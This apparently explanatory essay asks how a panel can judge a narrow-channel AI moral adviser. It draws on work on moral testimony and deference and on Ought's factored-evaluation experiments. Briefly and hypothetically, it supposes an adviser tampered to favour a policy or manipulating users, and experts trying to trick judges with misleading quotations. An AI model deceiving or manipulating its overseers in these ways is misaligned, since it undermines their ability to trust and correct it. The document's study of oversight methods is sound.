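Evidence of bias is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knew no pharmacology could still use that difference. Similarly, the panel can ask who built the adviser and whether they would profit from cheap power.

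The panel could also ask a second adviser. If the second is as likely as the first to be wrong or compromised, but independently of it, a second "yes" raises confidence from 77 to about 92 per cent, which is more than the panel gained by reading the argument. If the second adviser is a copy of the first, it will repeat the first one's "yes" whether or not the policy is permissible, and confidence stays at 77 per cent. The panel therefore needs to know how the advisers arrived at their answers. Two systems from different companies may have been trained on the same texts, and Goldman noted that experts in a field often share influences even if they have never influenced each other directly. He also thought that a small group of independent experts could outweigh a larger one whose members follow the same leaders.

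The panel could also test the adviser for consistency by asking whether the policy is morally wrong. An adviser rigged to say "yes" to everything would say "yes" again, revealing the tampering. If it says "no", the panel can rule out that kind of tampering, and its confidence rises to 90 per cent, assuming that honest advisers do not contradict themselves. But if the tampering makes the adviser favour this particular policy, it will also say "no", and the panel will have learned nothing.

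| What happens after the first "yes" | Confidence if the check works | When confidence stays at 77% |
|---|---|---|
| The panel reads the argument and accepts it | 88% | It would accept arguments for false conclusions just as often |
| A second adviser says "yes" | 92% | The second adviser copies the first |
| The adviser says "no" to the reversed question | 90% | The tampering favours this policy |

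Consistency questions can also reveal some of the adviser's reasons. The panel might ask, "Would your answer be different if later generations were poorer than us?" A "yes" would suggest that the answer depends on future people being rich, and members could judge that assumption for themselves. So the second premise of the argument holds for a channel that carries only the conclusion, but a panel that gets twenty one-bit answers could use some of them to learn what the conclusion depends on. The panel would have to think of the right questions, and it would still rely on the adviser to answer them honestly.

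### Why moral track records are hard to build

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a layperson can have. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still check some of an expert's answers because, as he observed, a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see whether one happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people have good reason to trust her next one.

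The panel can use this method for much of what the adviser says, comparing the adviser's past forecasts of energy prices or clean-up costs with what happened. But people will never be able to check in this way whether it was permissible to burden future generations. In a century they will know how much the clean-up cost and how rich everyone became, but they may still disagree about whether their ancestors acted wrongly.

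Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argued that we have no independent check for moral expertise like those we use to identify experts in other fields. People who disagree about a moral question usually also disagree about related questions and about whose judgment is good. Cholbi similarly argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. To grade the adviser's past moral answers, the panel would need a standard of right and wrong. A member who judges policies by their total benefits and a member who thinks that certain burdens need consent could give the same hundred answers very different scores.

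Lackey replies that people can recognise a good moral adviser even if they cannot tell who is right, because they can still tell who explains the issues clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. This may work for an ethics consultant in a hospital, but an adviser that can only say "yes" or "no" has hardly any opportunity to show these qualities. A wider channel would let it show them, but a manipulative system might then do so just as convincingly.

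The panel could also test the adviser on moral questions that almost everyone agrees about, such as whether slavery was wrong. Wrong answers would show that the adviser was bad, but right answers would be much weaker evidence that it was good, because it could give them just by repeating what most people think. People are divided on the policy, so an adviser that worked this way would have no agreed answer to repeat, and its perfect score would be almost no evidence that its "yes" was correct.

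## Is it worse to take a moral conclusion on trust than a factual one?

Even if the panel could confirm that its adviser is nearly always right about moral questions, many people would find it odd for the members to vote on the adviser's "yes" alone, though the same people accept a doctor's diagnosis on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an everyday example. A friend's word is clearly enough to justify believing that the taco truck is open, but it is much less clear that her word can justify believing that eating the beef tacos is wrong.

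If this difference is real, how much people lose by relying on a narrow channel depends on the subject. A panel needs little more than a trustworthy figure when it asks how fast waste containers corrode, but it may need more than a trustworthy answer when it asks what it is morally permitted to do to its descendants.

Philosophers call a statement about morality "moral testimony", and Alison Hills calls it "pure" if it comes without reasons. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives her explanation of what is odd about trusting pure moral testimony, and *Moral Testimony* (2013) compares that explanation with its rivals. One rival is that there is nothing to know in morality. But anyone who believed that ought to stop making moral judgments, whereas people who won't defer to others on whether eating meat is wrong want to judge for themselves. Another is that reliable moral advisers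 are hard to find. Hills accepts that this is part of the explanation, but the same doubt applies to people's own judgment, so it can't explain why they would rather rely on themselves.

### Six abilities that a "yes" does not supply

Hills's own explanation is that people need moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. To understand why a moral claim p is true, a person has to judge that p is true and that q is the reason, and she needs six abilities. For the panel, p is "this policy is permissible", and q could be "the people who pay for the clean-up will be much richer than we are". Hills also uses p′ and q′ for a similar claim and its reason, which here could concern a town whose residents want to leave the repair of their sea wall to their grandchildren.

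| Someone who understands why p can | A panel that has received only "yes" |
|---|---|
| follow another person's explanation of why p | has no explanation to follow, though its members could probably follow one |
| explain why p in her own words | can tell the public only what the adviser answered |
| conclude that p from the information that q | has not learned that the wealth of later generations bears on the answer |
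| conclude that p′ from the information that q′ | cannot tell whether the answer carries over to the sea wall |
| give the right explanation, q, when told that p | knows p, but has to guess whether the reason is wealth, consent or something else |
| give the right explanation, q′, when told that p′ | has learned nothing that would help to explain a verdict on the sea wall |

A member who has thought about the future for years may already have all six abilities, but she did not get them from the adviser. From the adviser's "yes" she knows which conclusion to explain, which helps her somewhat in working back to its reason. But if she decides the reason is wealth when the adviser relied on something else, she has no way to find out.

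A wider channel would not give her all six abilities either. She could follow the reason stated in the adviser's 400 words and put it in her own words, but she would need practice to deal with the sea wall. Hills thinks moral understanding resembles know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which people rarely acquire by listening to a description. Unlike a bare "yes", an argument gives the panel something to practise on.

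Conveying why a moral conclusion is true may take only a few bits. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that someone who is told an act is wrong because it is cruel learns both that it is wrong and why. If the recipient has a printed list of 32 sentences, five bits are enough to select one that includes a reason, such as "Yes, because later generations will be richer". The length of a message therefore matters less for understanding than whether it contains a reason.

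Hills values these abilities mainly because they help a person judge new cases correctly and let her do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest, and thought that only the first man's action had moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make the action right. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, and someone who merely has access to one.

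Robert Howell, another philosopher, worries instead that someone who learns from a trusted source that she ought to give to the needy may know it yet feel no urge to give. Her new belief may also be unconnected to her other moral beliefs. Hills replies that people who simply see that something is right can be just as unmoved, and that a true belief taken on trust could come first, with the feelings and connections developing later.

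Critics have also questioned her list. In a later article, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that it is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A member who grew up beside a waste site may understand something about the policy that no argument could teach her. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that people would therefore do better to disregard reliable testimony. Hearing the "yes" does not reduce the panel's understanding.

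That objection seems right about a single answer, and Hills's later position allows for it. In 2009 she wrote that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing is unacceptable. By 2013 she described trusting moral testimony as usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She thought some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it.

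### A true belief that is not one's own

A person can have all the abilities Hills describes without having made up her own mind. The adviser could drill a member in its argument until she could explain it fluently and apply it to sea walls. If she accepted the argument only because the adviser told her to, and would have accepted the opposite one just as readily, she has lost autonomy but not understanding.

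The reverse can also happen. Another member heats a large house and knows she wants cheap power. After some thought, she decides she can't trust her own judgment on this question and follows the adviser this once. She doesn't understand why the policy is permissible, but she chose when to rely on someone else and why. An explanation would give her the understanding she lacks, but it wouldn't help the member who was ready to accept any explanation the adviser gave her.

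Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) gives the strictest version of the autonomy argument. Wolff held that a responsible person may do what someone else tells him, but not because they told him. He can learn about his obligations as one mathematician learns from another, by hearing an argument and recognising that it is valid, but not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of places they have never seen. On this view, he cannot learn his obligations to future generations from a bare "yes", because it gives him no argument to assess.

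Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, grants Wolff this demanding standard and asks what it forbids. To answer, he distinguishes obeying from being guided. Suppose a driver is following another car to a restaurant. She doesn't know why they are turning left, but she is still deciding whether to follow. If the other car runs a red light and she does too, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she was following it. A soldier who carries out any order because an officer gave it, by contrast, has tried to hand over responsibility for his actions. By this standard, a panel that votes for the policy solely because the adviser answered "yes" has obeyed, and the people who live near the waste site could fairly reject "the adviser told us" as an answer.

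A member could also use the same "yes" to check her own reasoning. Nguyen compares this to homework that students have to do themselves. They can't copy a classmate's answer but can compare answers afterwards, and a student whose answer differs has good reason to look for a mistake. Similarly, the member could think the question through, conclude that the policy is wrong, and then treat the adviser's disagreement as evidence about how well her judgment is working. That is not a moral claim, so even Wolff's standard lets her take it from someone else. In Nguyen's view, this makes her more autonomous, because she does all the moral reasoning herself and then checks it.

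Nguyen makes the same case about understanding. The member understands her reasons for thinking the policy wrong, and she also understands why the disagreement should make her less sure. Nguyen suspects that autonomy and understanding are separate and genuine requirements, but thinks the same kind of person fails both, one who leaves the reasoning to others.

Nguyen draws on Philip Nickel, who derives the duty to understand from the duty to act rightly. People who understand their reasons can adjust when circumstances change. If the government moved the waste site closer to a river after the adviser had told the panel "yes", members who did not know the adviser's reasons could not tell whether the answer still held. Nguyen argues that the same aim of getting things right should make people check their moral judgment against other people's. On his account, a member who ignored the adviser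 altogether would neglect her duty, much as she would if she made no effort to understand.

A narrow channel can support this kind of check, because one bit is enough. But the members have to form their own views before they hear the answer, or they will have nothing to compare it with.

The distinction is also harder to maintain when a question has only two answers. Nguyen says that disagreement can make a person less confident in her moral belief but cannot give her a new one. On the invented figures used earlier for the adviser's honesty and accuracy, a member who is 40 per cent confident that the policy is permissible should become about 69 per cent confident after a "yes". She now thinks the policy is probably permissible, although she has found no moral reason in its favour. Nguyen could say that she should only suspend judgment, but that is little help when she has to vote.

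### Why deferring may be a duty

Sliwa thinks strange examples have misled philosophers. People take moral advice all the time. She describes a couple whose families have both offered money for their wedding. The couple aren't sure whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more, so they consult a friend whose judgment they trust. They may know exactly how the parents would react and still not know whether the request is reasonable, so they want a moral judgment from the friend.

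The couple have two good reasons to trust her. Their own interests may bias them, since they would have to pay for whatever the parents don't. She may also be better at telling fair from unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Hills would reply that the couple are taking advice, which people examine critically before accepting, rather than simply believing what they hear. Sliwa answers that more reflection is sometimes bad for a biased person, who may use it to talk themselves back into what suits them. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* (Lewis, 2019) argues that counterexamples based on moral advice face problems however their proponents fill in the details.

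Sliwa's point about bias applies strongly to the panel. Its members would benefit from the cheap power, while the people who will pay for the clean-up haven't been born yet and so can't be on the panel.

She also has an explanation for the strange examples. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save her. We are disturbed that he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to phone. The meat-eater who asks a friend has a different problem. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so another equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. The owner of a disputed Monet has the same problem with a factual question if he asks just one of the quarrelling experts whether the painting is genuine.

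David Enoch makes a more demanding case for deference. *A defense of moral deference* (2014) connects the problem with how people should act when they are unsure what is right. According to his summary of the argument, *Moral Deference*, people have a moral duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If an expert is more likely to be right than they are, deferring can be admirable and sometimes obligatory.

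On the earlier figures, the panel gets 60 questions in a hundred right by itself and the adviser gets 82. If the questions were about how to treat other people, a panel that insisted on its own judgment would make 22 more wrong decisions per hundred than one that followed the adviser. Its members might gain in understanding, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and it would be hard to justify that harm to them by pointing to the panel's moral development.

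Enoch still agrees that something about deference seems fishy, which he traces to the emotions that go with moral judgment. A decent person is upset by the suffering of the families near the waste site, not only by the thought that "something wrong" is happening there, and a bare verdict gives her only that thought. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about opaque evidence of any kind in moral matters, and a one-word answer is very opaque. On his account, this unease doesn't show that deferring is a mistake.

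### When nobody can confirm that the adviser is reliable

Both defences assume that the person has good reason to trust the source. Sliwa thinks such reasons are easy to find. You may have seen a friend judge well before, someone you trust may have recommended her, or you may have asked her related questions and found her answers sensible. Sliwa rejects McGrath's demand for an independent check on moral expertise. She argues that people have no such check on their own moral judgment either, and that they cannot test anyone's eyesight without relying on eyesight.

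This reply succeeds against anyone who distrusts the adviser just because nobody can grade it, but it doesn't show that an AI system is as easy to judge as a friend. People have long experience of how loyalty, tiredness or self-interest can distort a friend's judgment, and can often see it happening. They have very little experience of how an AI system's moral judgment fails.

Sliwa's own explanation of the meat case also counts against the panel. She holds that testimony is not a reliable source of belief on controversial questions, and what the living owe to the unborn is controversial. An adviser from another company might have answered "no". Her argument would support asking the adviser whether a leaflet misleads the people who live near the site, but it gives the panel little reason to settle its main question the same way.

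Enoch's argument is harder to reject, because it requires only that the adviser is more likely to be right than the panel. Suppose the members think its accuracy on moral questions could be anything from 50 to 90 per cent, with every value equally likely. The average is 70 per cent, which still beats their own 60 per cent, so uncertainty alone doesn't remove the duty to defer. But if the range runs from 30 to 80 per cent, the average is 55, and they should trust themselves. Because moral track records are so hard to build, the members can't tell which range is right, so they don't know whether Enoch's principle, which may well be sound, requires them to defer.

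The number of people who consult the same system also matters. A friend's bad advice spoils one wedding, but if a thousand panels follow the same adviser, they will all be wrong when it is. Each panel may still reduce its own risk of acting wrongly by following the adviser, so a duty to minimise one's own risk does not account for the danger of shared errors.

Recent philosophical work on AI mostly favours weighing an AI's answers rather than obeying them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, rejects pre-emption, the view that an AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The paper covers fields with recognised experts, such as medicine, so it leaves open whether moral questions need a stricter rule.

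Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, think it particularly inappropriate to defer to language models on moral questions, because these systems produce text from statistical patterns in language, without any commitment to truth. A reader can still learn from the reasons a model gives, since she judges for herself whether they are good. If that is correct, a bare "yes" from a model gives her no good basis for a moral conclusion, because she should not defer to it and has no reasons to weigh. But people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to truth either. A better objection to deferring is that nobody has shown how accurate language models are on contested moral questions.

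Landes and colleagues also tested whether people defer in practice, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice changed their answers just as much. Advice with good reasons persuaded them no more than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have put them off. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that unexplained recommendations influenced moral judgments less than explained ones, which had about as much influence as social pressure from people. So it is unclear whether a one-word answer would leave people freer to make up their own minds than an explained one.

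### One decision or ten years of reflection

Even Sliwa thinks that a person can defer too much. She describes Maria, who has so little self-confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up her autonomy, and that it would be just as troubling if she let him decide what she wears and eats. Peter, in an example by Karen Jones, is committed to treating women fairly but bad at noticing subtle sexism. Jones thinks he should have taken the word of the women he knew. Unlike Maria, he would have relied on others to correct a particular weakness and still judged for himself elsewhere.

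The difference matters most when the purpose of a process is reflection. Suppose the government gives the panel ten years to work out what the country owes to later generations. If the government only wants correct answers, a reliable adviser could list them in an afternoon. But it may want citizens to reach a view they can explain, defend and revise, which the list wouldn't achieve even if every answer were true.

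Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, warn that advisers which give no reasons could leave people with less practice at moral judgment and therefore less skill. If the adviser became unavailable, its users would be no better at judging than before. They recommend systems that ask users questions instead of telling them what to do. Such a system could use a narrow channel, since "Who has no say in this?" could be one of the 32 permitted sentences.

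Nguyen suggests, in a note, that the mistakes young people make by not deferring to their parents may lead to better judgment later. But that improvement could take a long time to make up for the mistakes. Suppose the panel considers a hundred questions a year, and the adviser would always get 82 right. The members get 60 right in the first year, and practice adds three a year until they reach 90. They would make 92 more mistakes than the adviser over the first eight years, do better from the ninth year, and make up the difference only in the twenty-first. The people they wronged early on might gain nothing from the improvement.

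The government could avoid much of this loss by separating decisions from reflection. On votes that cannot wait, it could give the adviser's answer as much weight as the evidence of the adviser's reliability supports. Meanwhile, the panel could work through the same questions without seeing the adviser's answers, write down its reasons, and then compare its answers with the adviser's.

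## What happened in experiments where each worker saw only a small part of the task?

A panel that works through a question itself could divide the work so that no member reads enough of the adviser's argument to be persuaded by it. Whether the panel could still reach good answers depends on how well people can solve or judge a problem when each person sees only a piece of it. Researchers have tested this with people since 2018, and more recently with language models.

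Researchers call this way of splitting up a task factored cognition. It goes further than an ordinary division of labour because each piece has to make sense to someone who doesn't know what it is for. Everybody in a car factory knows that the product is a car, but a worker in factored cognition might complete one step of a physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics.

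Ought, a non-profit research group, wanted AI systems to help with open-ended questions, such as which policies would slow climate change. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) says the group began with people because machine learning systems could not yet reason about such questions. People had to do the work that machines would take over later. Ought's results bear on iterated amplification because Christiano's tree of copies can succeed only if many small pieces of reasoning add up to a large one. Christiano was one of Ought's donors.

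Some of the first trials used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Groups of seven to ten people, many from AI research organisations, usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Ought found that questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. It also concluded that the time limit made the task harder than necessary, and that limiting how many characters each person could read would be better.

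### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A solver needs a mathematical idea as well as a working program, and Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Each Relay player had ten minutes and then left notes and code for another player, who had not seen any of the earlier work.

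Ought recruited 103 volunteers, who began 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged only 72 minutes per problem, which might not have been enough for one person either, so the result is not a clear failure. Ought also noted that some of the volunteers could not have solved these problems under any conditions. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than solo work, and said it had not compared the two rigorously.

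The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. Each digit of a step number differs by one from the next, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused. That line was still in the program at the end of the chain, and Ought thought it had probably contributed to the failure.

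To find the fault, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that. But a player could have discovered that a fault existed by checking the program's answer for ten-digit numbers. Only 9876543210 qualifies, because the digits must run straight up or straight down and a number can't begin with zero. If the program worked as Ought described, it would have missed the 9 and reported that no such number existed. A player could make this check without understanding the code, and Ought listed tests of this sort among the strategies that seemed to help.

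Players also did better when someone had left them a clear next step. One player recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems, he opened ten pages of notes and spent his whole turn reading them. Relay limited people's time but not what they could read, so it mainly shows how much of a short turn people spend catching up.

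### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people solve problems in pieces to having them judge other people's answers in pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Rebuilding experts' abilities out of tiny steps is also wasteful if the experts can already produce good answers. The change made the experiments more like the panel's situation, since the panel must decide whether to accept an adviser's answer.

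In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, less than the full review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each started a new round in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to it.

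Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown that dividing a task among workers who each saw only a small part of it worked reliably. It had expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found depended on the rules of the game or on music reviews. The number of rounds also grew. In an extreme case, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 questions after more than two months without answering the original question.

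### Arguments about film reviews

William Saunders, who had coined the term "low-bandwidth overseer", then helped run an experiment in which an expert wrote the whole argument beforehand so that it could not keep growing. He and his colleagues at Ought described the experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

The reviews came from film critic Roger Ebert's website, which also publishes other critics' work. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then defended the claim with a claim tree, an argument in which subclaims support the main claim and quotations support the subclaims. Another expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the review.

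Each judge saw a single step. One might see the main claim with its subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the trees had subclaims between the claim and the quotations, for an average of 4.2 steps. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

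The depth-0 judges had no evidence, so as expected they did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they classified 20 of 51 claims correctly.

Ought turned several judges' estimates into a decision by taking a percentile of them and comparing it with a threshold. If four judges rate a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so a threshold of 23 per cent would reject the step. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges nearly a veto. Ought wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, so for each depth it chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80 per cent.

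| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, which would be a useful safeguard if the result held up. But they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and the procedure improved on that by 18 percentage points.

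Even that gain is doubtful, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. This can inflate results, as in the depth-0 column, where judges with no evidence achieved perfect precision. Other settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The 0.59 represents 29 correct answers out of 49, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eight.

The results depended so much on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were above 50 per cent for most steps, including many that supported false claims. The best setting compensated for this with something close to a rule that a claim fails if any judge rates any step below 23 per cent. An average tree received about 32 judgments, so a true claim had many chances to fail.

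The earlier calculation assumed that panel members accept 90 per cent of arguments for true conclusions and 40 per cent of arguments for false ones. Ought's figures can replace these guesses, at least for film reviews. With the best setting, acceptance by the judges would raise the panel's confidence from 77 to about 97 per cent. But with the more ordinary setting that Ought used to examine the judges' mistakes, they accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones, so their acceptance would raise the panel's confidence only to about 82 per cent.

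The experiment also did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. This matters because supporters of factored cognition hope to judge long arguments by making trees deeper, and Ought wanted to eventually judge claims about whole collections of books. Some depth-2 judges could read 600 characters of evidence, while depth-1 judges could read only 400, so even a clear difference might have come from the extra text.

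Ought also listed other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims, knew the aims of the experiment and picked claims that suited small trees. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, so they could have learned more than they were supposed to know. Evans (2020) shared the results on a forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no newer results.

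### Quotations that mislead out of context

Ought's account of the mistakes is more useful than the accuracy figures, because careful judges would probably make some of the same mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from Ebert's review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words will reasonably picture teenagers. But Ebert meant that the characters were immature adults, and elsewhere in the review he mentioned that one was a college graduate.

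If S is the claim, q the quotations and t the whole review, Ought described the pattern as

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotations were accurate and, read alone, supported the claim. The judge would have had to read the rest of the review to see that they were misleading. A rebuttal could have corrected her, but it had to be a quotation of about 200 characters, and the relevant remarks were scattered through the review. Ought found that some misleading quotations needed a rebuttal of perhaps 300 characters, while others needed context from throughout a review of about 5,000 characters.

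Correcting the judge takes surprisingly little information, less than four bits of evidence about the claim. Her probability has to fall from 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2 in favour) to 0.1 (odds of 9 to 1 against), so the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of 13.5. Suppose it does so through three separate hints, each of which divides the odds by about 2.4. A rebuttal with room for only one hint would bring her down from 60 to 38 per cent, leaving her unsure. She would need all three to get below 10 per cent.

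A rebutter who could write freely might say, "These people are adults, and one has finished college." The rule about quotations existed because nobody can invent a quotation, while a judge who accepts a rebutter's summary has to trust the rebutter unless others check the summary. Ought did propose allowing rebuttals in the form of claims, each with supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own, which would make the tree larger.

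The same thing could easily happen to the panel. Suppose one member sees only the sentence "No residents objected at the public hearing" and has to say whether it suggests that the people near the waste site accept the policy. She says yes. Another member has a sentence saying that the government announced the hearing the evening before. Both sentences are true and neither is manipulative, but the first member would change her answer if she saw the second sentence too.

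### Evidence that nobody notices is missing

Overlooking missing evidence was the most common mistake and contributed to eight of the nine false claims that the judges accepted at the more ordinary setting. In one of these trees, the main claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics, described the heated reaction to it and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

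These subclaims seem to support the main claim, but none of them gives his reason for being glad. In fact he admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges supplied the missing reason themselves without noticing, and the rebutter could not point out the gap because no passage in the review stated what the review left out. Unlike the mistake in the high-school example, this one did not depend on hidden context. The judges had all the subclaims and could have seen that they didn't establish the conclusion. Ought thought that steps like this one were too complicated, and that smaller steps and more practice might help.

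The judges rejected 12 true claims, six of them partly because the evidence was too indirect to quote. In one review, the critic spent a paragraph describing the rude people a decent woman meets in a day, including a man who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but the critic doesn't say so in any single sentence. The experts' mistakes in building trees contributed to eight of the rejections, so the judges might have accepted some of these claims if the trees had been better.

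### Faster wheels without better understanding

Ought's judges had to work out whether an argument was sound, but people can improve something step by step without anybody knowing why it works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured both improvement and understanding in an experiment in France, described in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements.

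The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see only the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Between the first student and the fifth, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, which cut the time down the track from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres an hour.

After the attempts, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students in the chains and 4.47 for the fifth, so understanding did not improve. Random guessing among the three permitted answers would have scored about 3.3, so the students had some understanding.

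This narrow channel carried about 29 bits for two arrangements, plus a few more for the speeds, which is close to the 27 bits that Christiano considered probably safe. It carried no explanations, but it was enough for the chains to achieve about 70 per cent of the improvement still possible after the first student.

In 14 further chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, or roughly 340 bits by Shannon's estimate. This made the channel more than ten times as wide, but speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding barely changed, although the last students in these chains scored slightly better than those in chains without theories.

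Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. A wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to turn, and if it has more weight at the top and on the right, which gives it more energy to release at the start. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 learned only about the first effect, 17 only about the second, and six about both, while 18 received an irrelevant theory.

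Reading a partial theory narrowed the designs students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle built mostly compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test questions about that effect and worse on those about energy. Derex and colleagues found the same pattern among students who had received no theory but happened to try only balanced wheels. This suggests the theories misled people mainly by steering their experiments, though the analysis was exploratory. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex said that people "get stuck with a partially correct solution".

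Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, objected in the same article that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, since they did not tinker at random. Derex and colleagues also found that the students had useful intuitions about where to put the weights. The experiment therefore shows that a group can improve its results without improving its understanding, but not that it could have done so with no understanding.

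The chains succeeded because every student learned how fast each wheel had gone. A student who didn't know why a wheel was fast could still copy it and try a small change. The panel could likewise improve a waste container by testing versions for corrosion and keeping the best. But it has no comparable test for whether one answer about future generations is better than another.

### Language models as the workers

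Language models are in some ways better suited to factored cognition than people are. They don't get bored, and researchers can start a new copy with no memory of other steps, which prevents the contamination that was a problem in Ought's experiments. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used these advantages to complete a task far longer than any Relay problem.

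The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy of the model received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. For each move, several copies answered independently until one answer led every other by three votes. The system also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion.

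Voting was essential. If each copy is right with probability p and an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing all s steps without a mistake is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

if one assumes that all wrong answers to a step agree with one another. Suppose the copies are right 999 times in 1,000. If the first answer always wins, the chance of finishing is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three to about 99.9 per cent. The real system used a lead of three and finished without an error, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

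The position of 20 disks on three pegs takes about 32 bits to describe. Apart from the fixed instructions, which people could read in advance, the workers saw only slightly more than Christiano's safe figure. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that workers limited to very short messages can complete a long, exact task. But it confirms Saunders's warning that people would have to work out the method explicitly beforehand.

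Meyerson and colleagues distinguished "execution" (following a plan) from "insight" (finding one), and tested execution. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the workers would still have followed it through a million steps of voting. The researchers also tried letting models split up a task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But they left open whether there are important problems that cannot be split into small steps, or for which a way to do so would be too hard to discover.

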